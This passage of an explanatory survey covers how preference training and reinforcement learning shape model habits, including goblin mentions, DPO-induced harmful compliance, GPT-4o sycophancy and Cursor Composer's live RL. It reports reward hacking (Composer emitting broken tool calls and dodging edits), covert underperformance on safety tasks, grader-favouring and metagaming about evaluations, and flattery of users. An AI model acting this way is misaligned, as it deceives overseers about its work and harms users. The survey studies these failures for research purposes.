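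Influence functions usually start from one example of the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that this tends to select training text that shares words with the example instead of text that caused the behaviour. They instead measured the influence of training data on a direction inside the model that represents a concept. Simple approximations to this method worked as well as standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast, but they became less accurate when the data differed substantially from the original distribution.

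### Tracing by differences in activity

Goodfire's method for finding individual examples does not estimate the effect of removing them. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed it on the earlier OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They had noticed that DPO made this model comply with harmful requests when the prompt also included an instruction about format. The DPO version always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the user added a limit of 50 words. The SFT version refused both requests.

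They collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed in this way. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the SFT model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the harmful response. The mean of these differences is a vector representing the change in behaviour. They computed a similar vector for each of the 378,000 training pairs, preferred response minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the behaviour vector.

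This ranking measures resemblance, so retraining is needed to show that the pairs cause the behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in school mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

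Scoring all the pairs with Goodfire's method cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based method related to influence functions cost $320 and a language-model judge cost $500, and both reduced the behaviour less at this scale. Both did better than Goodfire's method when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, so the advantage of Goodfire's method is in finding a large set of examples responsible for the behaviour.

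The OLMo 2 responses came from 20 models, and GPT-4o chose the preferred one in each pair. Xiao and Aranguri reduced the behaviour by 84% by dropping every pair with a response from any of four of these models. But the four models differed between ranking methods, so the result is weak evidence that any particular model's responses caused the behaviour.

Compliance may also be unusually easy to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes testing several attribution methods on a simplified version of Olmo 3's SFT stage, with 25,000 examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples generally worked little better than removing random ones, with refusal the main exception. A method based on resemblance could also miss causes that look nothing like the behaviour, such as the number lists in the owl experiment.

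### What the fixes achieved

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to stop a model learning an unwanted concept from preference data:

- *Filtering* removes the pairs, or the words within them, that teach it.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction.
- *Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights need not change to produce the behaviour.
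- *Reward shaping* adds a correction to the margin in the DPO loss.

Suppose the preferred response complies, the rejected one refuses, and reward shaping adds a correction of 4 to the margin. The strength of the pair's gradient at the start of training then falls from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−4) = 0.018, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. If the preferred response is the refusal, the correction subtracts 4 from the margin, and the initial gradient strength nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.98.

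Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in safety. The other methods had these results on Olmo, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 32-billion-parameter model second:

| Training | Harmful responses (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.0 / 9.0 | 89.6 / 90.0 | 54.1 / 58.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 13.2 / 14.3 | 98.0 / 100 | 62.9 / 69.8 |
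| Activation steering | 9.4 / 11.6 | 91.6 / 99.6 | 62.7 / 70.1 |
| Filtering out 5% of pairs | 5.8 / 5.1 | 93.2 / 97.6 | 63.3 / 68.8 |
| Reward shaping | 1.4 / 3.4 | 80.4 / 96.4 | 64.0 / 68.9 |

General ability stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO in every case. But on the smaller model, reward shaping kept harmful responses low partly by refusing a fifth of the harmless requests, more than the SFT model refused. Filtering looks like the better compromise for that model. The team tried several settings on the smaller model and reported the best, which may slightly overstate the results. They used one setting per method on the larger model, where reward shaping did well with a weaker correction.

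The fixes also worked on habits the researchers had planted. When they rewrote about 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to benchmark tasks. All four methods greatly reduced how often it did so.

Narrow habits that had arisen by themselves were much harder to remove. On 100 prompts asking for resources on sensitive topics, the number of broken links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Removing 9,732 pairs whose preferred response contained a link reduced the number only to 354. Flattery in physics rose from 1.3 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, and the strongest correction lowered it to 1.8. Filtering out the fish stories had almost no effect, much as deleting date-related prompts had not fixed Gemini's date confusion. Bhalla and colleagues found a substantially larger cluster of these stories in the SFT data, so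 the model had learned to write them before DPO made it write them more often.

They also point to their assumption that concepts are independent. When they tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, others, such as tables and emoji, often became rarer too. A correction for flattery in physics faces the same difficulty, because flattery on other subjects uses many of the same features.

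### Why the data had to be public

In September 2026, Ai2 said Goodfire had needed its individual preference pairs, checkpoints from before and after preference training, training recipe and evaluation suite. The pairs show which response was preferred. Researchers need the SFT checkpoint to measure internal activity and to restart training, and the recipe lets them change the data while keeping everything else the same.

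Goodfire needed the preference data to remove 5% of the pairs and retrain the model. Without it, Goodfire could still have measured the finished model's harmful responses, but comparing the checkpoints from before and after preference training would have shown only that this training changed the behaviour. Google DeepMind could run comparable experiments on Gemini because it had its own training data, but outsiders can't repeat them.

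Publication also lets others check Goodfire's work, which matters because the company sells Silico, a product based on these methods. Anyone can look up the fish stories in Goodfire's online viewer of the Dolci clusters, or retrain Olmo without those stories.

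## A reward that spread across models: OpenAI's goblins

Goodfire deliberately gave a model a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's models had earlier picked up by accident. In OpenAI's models, the habit began in reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward meant to make one of ChatGPT's personalities more playful. It then spread to conversations where the reward had never applied, and reached later models through reused training data.

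### Where the goblins clustered

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins its account in November 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI was not very concerned about the increases at that point.

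GPT-5.4 used the words even more a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

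The instructions could explain why a nerdy assistant mentioned goblins, but not why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the RL that trained models to follow personality instructions. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Since each comparison was within the same task, the difference can't be due to goblins turning up more often on easy tasks.

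### How a reward selects a trait

RL makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, along with everything they contain. Let r(y) be the reward for response y and r̄ the model's average reward. A *policy-gradient* method changes the weights in the direction

E[ (r(y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y) ]

which raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers that of the others. Like a preference label, the reward covers the whole response, so the update can't separate the good explanation from the goblin in the middle of it.

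Now let z(y) be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of responses that have it. Suppose, for simplicity, that one small step adds η(r(y) − r̄) to the log-probability of each response. The trait's share then changes by approximately

Δp ≈ η · Cov(z, r) = η · p(1 − p) · (r̄₁ − r̄₀)

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards with and without the trait. Any trait that goes together with above-average reward becomes more common, whether or not it did anything to earn that reward.

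Suppose a trait appears in 10% of rollouts, and responses with it score 0.58 while the others score 0.50. The average is 0.508, so responses with the trait score 0.072 above it and the others 0.008 below. With η = 1, the trait's share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.0072, from 10% to about 10.7%. That change is hard to notice, but each step raises the trait's log-odds by about 0.08, so it reaches half of all responses after 28 steps and 90% after 55. A trait that started at 0.1% would need 59 steps to reach 10%, which is one way a habit can grow for a long time before it alarms anyone.

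The first step would be the same if the grader rewarded only playfulness. Suppose playful responses score 0.2 higher, and 60% of the responses with goblins are playful, compared with 20% of the rest. Responses with goblins again score 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 higher on average. Once every response is playful, though, responses with goblins no longer score higher than the rest, and their share settles at 25%, which was their share of playful responses at the start. If the grader rewards goblins directly, their share keeps rising towards 100%.

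OpenAI's account contains elements of both. The company says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, but it also describes a feedback loop that begins with a reward for playful style, in which some of the rewarded examples contain creature words. The audit doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it compared outputs with and without creature words but did not hold playfulness fixed. It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures over, say, puns.

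The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, would limit the trait's growth. If responses with the trait score 0.58 and others score 0.50, the trait's share stops growing at about 20% with β = 0.1 and above 99% with β = 0.01. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for strategies on reasoning problems. If one strategy's reward is far enough ahead of the next best, relative to β, it takes nearly all of the probability despite the penalty.

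### Why the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But it found that mentions of the two words rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

This follows naturally from training one set of weights. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i. If a training step uses rollout j, and Aⱼ is that rollout's reward relative to the average, then to first order

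change in log π(i) ≈ η · Aⱼ · Uᵢᵀ Uⱼ

Training on one response therefore raises the probability of any other response whose gradient points in a similar direction. Huang and colleagues applied this formula to different solutions to the same mathematics problem and found that solutions using the same method reinforce each other much more than solutions using different methods. The same algebra applies when the two responses answer different prompts.

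Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a goblin are a in ordinary conversations and a + b in Nerdy ones. A reward that applies only to Nerdy conversations pushes a and b up equally, because both add to the log-odds there. If each rises by 0.35, the odds of a goblin double in Nerdy conversations and rise by 42% in ordinary ones. If the model had only the shared weight a, the same doubling in Nerdy conversations would also occur in ordinary ones. The nearly equal growth that OpenAI saw suggests that most of the change was shared. A reward confined to Nerdy conversations also provides no correction when goblins start appearing elsewhere.

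OpenAI's evidence here is observational. The two curves could have risen together because of something else in the training run, and OpenAI doesn't report a second run without the Nerdy reward, the kind of test Goodfire used to check its explanations of Olmo's habits. OpenAI is fairly cautious, saying the evidence suggests transfer from the Nerdy training. Together with the audit of the rewards, the evidence makes transfer a convincing explanation of why the habit grew, though perhaps not of how it began, since OpenAI thinks it may have started before GPT-5.1.

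### How GPT-5.5 inherited it

The habit could also spread through training data, because OpenAI uses some RL rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A habit grows from one model to the next when developers favour responses that contain it. If 10% of an older model's responses mention a creature, and developers are 1.2 times as likely to keep those responses as the others, the share in the new training data is 11.8%. After five such rounds it is about 22%. Without this selection, a model that learned perfectly from a random sample of the older model's responses would mention goblins about as often as the older model did. Imitation can also carry a habit between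 settings, because a response written under the Nerdy instructions can end up in the training data for ordinary conversation.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after launch, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the repairs came too late for it. OpenAI made them in several places:

- In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, because the instructions that had prompted most of them were gone, but this left the model's weights as they were.
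- It removed the reward that favoured goblins from later training.
- It filtered training data containing creature words.
- For GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees had immediately noticed the goblins, it added an instruction to the prompt.

The instruction, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbade mentioning a list of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to what the user had asked. It became public before the explanation did, because OpenAI had posted the Codex prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in that prompt. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, for users who prefer it that way. Such a prompt only hides the habit, which remains in the model's weights.

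Filtering is more likely to work here than it was with Gemini's date confusion, because the habit is the use of a particular word, which a text search can find. But filtering by word would leave the playful style that the reward also encouraged, and some traits pass from teacher to student without any visible sign. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each model from the first generation on learned from numbers instead of text about owls, yet a preference for owls survived ten generations, falling from 56% of responses in the first to 21% in the tenth.

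### Measuring the pressures

The goblins were easy to investigate because the word could be counted. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

A month later, a team from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour, published a general framework for such problems with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The team tested it across RL pipelines. A developer who knows which pressure made a misaligned trait more common can change that pressure instead of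 suppressing the trait afterwards. The researchers also want shared measurements because most of the debate about how RL changes traits has so far been qualitative.

An experiment on response length shows that knowing which traits go together with high reward isn't enough to predict how RL will change them. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a relation between a trait's covariance with reward and how the trait first responds to RL, using only the model from before RL begins. On competition mathematics and a set of logic puzzles, longer answers to the same problem tended to score lower. Covariance alone would therefore predict shorter answers, but the full relation predicted longer ones. For a prompt that asked for a direct answer within 32 tokens, the relation predicted shorter answers, and they did shrink, to 8 tokens by the fifth step.

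The simple rule fails because it treats all changes to the model as equally easy. For example, a model might write out the steps in half of its answers, which adds 100 tokens and raises the reward by 0.4. It might also ramble in half of its answers, independently of whether it writes out the steps, which adds 200 tokens and lowers the reward by 0.4. Longer answers then score worse on average. But if a small change to the weights makes the model write out the steps more often, while only a large one would stop it rambling, training first makes answers longer. In the experiment, a single direction of change accounted for at least 95% of the predicted lengthening on both kinds of problem.

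*Steepest Paths First* points out that the relation has the same form as an equation from quantitative genetics, which Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

β is the selection pressure on each trait, G measures how inherited variation in each trait covaries with variation in the others, and Δz̄ is the resulting change in the average traits. A breeder who selects cows only for milk will also change their size if the two traits share genes. Shared weights can link traits in a neural network in the same way. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it describes the start of training, and the covariances change as the model does.

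### When the trait is reasoning about the grader

A way of reasoning can spread by the same route as a word. Suppose a program checks only the final output of some code. Attempts that first work out what the program checks may pass more often than those that focus on what the user wanted. RL will then make that kind of reasoning more common. In the extreme case, this produces a *reward-seeker*, a model that chooses its actions because they will earn reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers this a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning steps.

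*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when RL would select such reasoning over habits that score well without thinking about reward. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets it dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. This is plausible because a trick that works on one type of task gets reinforced only on that type, while thinking about the grader could help on all of them. If the toy model is right, developers who broaden RL to make models more capable also make reward-seeking more likely.

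Some evidence from real models supports this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences as RL went on. They could favour these over the user's instructions and over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Earlier joint work examined *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or rewarded. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. The model could also correctly recognise an alignment test in which it was supposed to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded following every instruction.

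### Rewarding good behaviour

A reward for honesty might spread beyond its setting, as a reward for a playful style can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve areas such as health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. A good answer suggests a workaround, or else proposes updating only a few robots that are charging, with a plan for undoing the change. Each conversation came with its own criteria for scoring the response.

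The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. They trained the first on ordinary RL data and the second on the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

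The subject of the conversations hardly seemed to matter. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including ones for cheating on code and for deception in its written reasoning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas too.

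The evidence that a single underlying disposition to behave well explains these results is rather thin. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the rank correlation between one alignment evaluation and another averaged only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one test may easily do badly on the next. RL on these conversations also rewards a model for working out what the grader's criteria are likely to contain, so a model could do well on many alignment benchmarks because it is good at this. Independent benchmarks only reduce the problem, because a model may recognise those as tests too.

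The trained model was also less affected by prompts telling it to adopt a harmful character, while remaining just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful health advice. When the team fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its performance on health evaluations declined somewhat less than a comparison model's, and its behaviour on other subjects worsened much less. But the comparison model had been through no RL, so the protection may come from RL in general rather than this training in particular. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that separating the two effects will take further work.

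Outside researchers have repeated part of the study with public data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on the traits in areas left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks, and became harder to push into a harmful character. The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

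## Updating models on user feedback and on model output: GPT-4o and Composer

OpenAI's goblins spread because of a reward that the company itself had designed. In April 2025, several months before anyone noticed the goblins, OpenAI added a reward based on the opinions of ChatGPT's users, and GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, began to flatter people.

When a developer updates a model already in use, the current model affects the data for the next update through both the text it produces and its users' reactions.

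### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately, then combines them in a single model through new post-training. According to the post, the update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data.

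One of these changes was an extra reward in reinforcement learning (RL), based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's responses. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

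Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.14 less than a candid one, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.06. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores lower and RL makes it rarer, but with all three it scores 0.04 higher and RL makes it more common.

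OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

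### Why flattery passed the tests

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations didn't track sycophancy either. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable evaluations and A/B test, and decided to launch the model.

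The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same information as the new reward. A larger test would have measured the same things more precisely. If 55% of users prefer the flattering answer, for example, a test on a million people will give a figure very close to 55%.

A rating also comes too early. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the answer within seconds, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was any good.

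OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend after the launch. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the job advice, though long-term satisfaction still measures whether people are pleased.

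### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor deploys a checkpoint of Composer and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
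3. A training step adjusts all the weights.
4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If there is no significant regression, Cursor deploys it and the cycle starts again.

Most coding models learn in simulated environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but simulating the person giving the instructions is much harder, so Cursor uses real users. The short cycle keeps the training data *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Without on-policy data, Jackson and colleagues expect a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

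Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. ZenML reports in a database of case studies that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

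Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. But the rules for turning such signals into rewards still had gaps, and Jackson and colleagues describe two that Composer learned to exploit.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore began to produce broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. The problem arose because the model's own behaviour determined which examples the filter removed; discarding malformed examples from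 a fixed dataset would have been harmless. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer could postpone a risky edit by asking the user a question, and it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are welcome, but the reward never began to favour editing again, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

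Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely with live training but also easier to catch. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, whereas people who are trying to get work done will complain. The argument works only if the reward captures what users want and users can tell when they haven't got it. Programmers often can, because they see whether the code runs. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

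Cursor's more recent announcements do not mention real-time RL, but user data now enters training in another way. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a general model from July 2026, built with SpaceXAI, whose training included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents work with code. Training on this much user data makes it harder to keep test material separate. An old copy of Cursor's own codebase was included by accident, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

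### What users can't see

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how much a model can improve by learning from its users' reactions. In each run, a small Qwen3 model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The experiment included 127 runs, some simulating a year.

The judges had different information. One had the true outcome of each task, which no deployed system has. Another was the model itself, evaluating its own work. A third was a separate small classifier that was given only the user's request and reaction.

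Models that judged themselves improved at first and then got worse. The classifier's first version treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second still mistook polite thanks for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after one night of training on such examples. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed almost as well as runs given the true outcome, but they then declined until, by day 60, they were no better than the self-judging models. Their training examples were still correct, but there were too few of them.

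Those runs took place in a simulated shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. There the classifier classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Classifying reactions more accurately could not have fixed this, because the customers didn't know the model had failed.

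Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among the training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result. A few bad examples may affect larger models less, and real customers may be less polite than simulated ones. But Kongsilp's second benchmark resembles the situation of a ChatGPT user who asks for advice they can't check.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

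Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published record of repeated updating. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of them followed the public launch in July 2024. For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations, paid annotators to compare responses, trained reward models on the comparisons and used the reward models to train a new chat model.

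The target was engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much use there is among people who use them at all. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception: breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and they reduced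 it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the data mix.

Meta was more wary of raw user reactions than OpenAI had been. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, send a heart or give a thumbs-up, but found the signals noisy. Meta used only the continuation and thumbs-up signals, and only to choose fine-tuning examples. The main reward in RL came from the annotators' comparisons.

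The characters could still flatter people despite this precaution. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. Their response metrics include preachiness, needless refusals and walls of text, but not sycophancy, which an engagement target would reward if it made people come back.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred response 61% of the time in live chats from the same period. On the three later batches, up to December, its accuracy was 50% to 51%, about chance. RL on prompts from the latest model's traffic also gave 10.6% more depth than RL on prompts from earlier versions.

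### When the model changes its own data

Some of that drift would have happened anyway, since the product and its users were changing. But part of it probably came from the updates, because people talk differently to a model when its character changes. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues published a general theory of this kind of feedback, which they called *performative prediction*.

Instead of coming from one fixed distribution, the examples z come from D(θ), which depends on the weights θ of the deployed model. A developer who repeatedly collects data and retrains is computing

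θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure leaves it unchanged. It is then the best model for the data that it brings about.

Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to reach such a point. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. The *smoothness* β limits how much the loss's gradient changes when either the data or the weights change by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has in any direction. Now suppose two deployed models differ by a distance Δ. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the gradients differ by at most βεΔ. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most

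(εβ/γ) · Δ

If ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together and they converge on a single stable point. Otherwise, convergence isn't guaranteed, and retraining can diverge.

For an example with one weight, let θ be the amount of praise in an assistant's answers, and let z be the amount that a user likes best. Users who have never met the assistant want 1 unit on average, but they get used to what they receive, so the average becomes 1 + εθ. With the loss ½(z − θ)², both β and γ are 1, and retraining sets θ to the current average preference. Starting from an assistant that gives no praise, the amounts are:

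| Round of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 |

The praise settles at 2 units when ε = 0.5 but grows without limit when ε = 1.5, because each increase then makes users want a larger one.

The stable case is only partly reassuring. At 2 units the assistant gives users exactly what they want, so no test of their satisfaction would reveal a problem, but they wanted only 1 unit before they started using it. Stability means that the model and the data match, and they can match at a level nobody would have chosen at the start.

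The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, and nobody has measured ε for ChatGPT or Composer. It still helps distinguish the problem of stale training data from the problem of users' sensitivity to the model's behaviour. Cursor's five-hour cycle reduces the first problem by keeping the training data close to what the current model would produce, but it doesn't make users less sensitive. In the example with ε = 1.5, faster retraining would only make the praise grow sooner.

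### Model collapse

A model can also train on its own output, with no users in between. In the notation of the praise example, the new data then have an average of exactly θ, so ε = 1 and nothing pulls the model back towards where it began. Every model would be stable if the data were unlimited, but with limited data each generation adds its own sampling errors to those of the last. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called *model collapse*.

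The standard illustration uses a bell curve. Draw n numbers from it, calculate their average and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then draw n numbers from the new curve and repeat. A sample is slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the calculated variance is a little too small. On average it shrinks each time by the factor

1 − 1/n

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at around 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. The centre of the curve also shifts, usually by slightly less than one original standard deviation.

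When models are trained on other models' output, rare content disappears first. A phrase that occurs in one of every thousand documents has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 documents. If the next model learns only from a sample without the phrase, it may never write it, and later models then can't learn the phrase from that model's output.

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) ran the loop with a real language model. Armstrong had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write 160 passages about financial risk, trained it on 80 of them, and repeated the process twice. When the 80 passages were chosen at random, the model's *perplexity* on human-written passages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose by about 7.4 points per generation.

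### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve example throws away all earlier data at every step, which real developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked in 2024 what happens if each generation's output is added to the original data instead. In a linear regression model, they calculated the test error for both cases. When new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times what it was after one. When data accumulate, it is only

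1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100² ≈ 1.63

times as large, and it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64 times, however long the process continues. The squares appear because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data. Its errors shift the model by 1/i as much, and the test error depends on the square of that shift. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in experiments with small language models and image generators.

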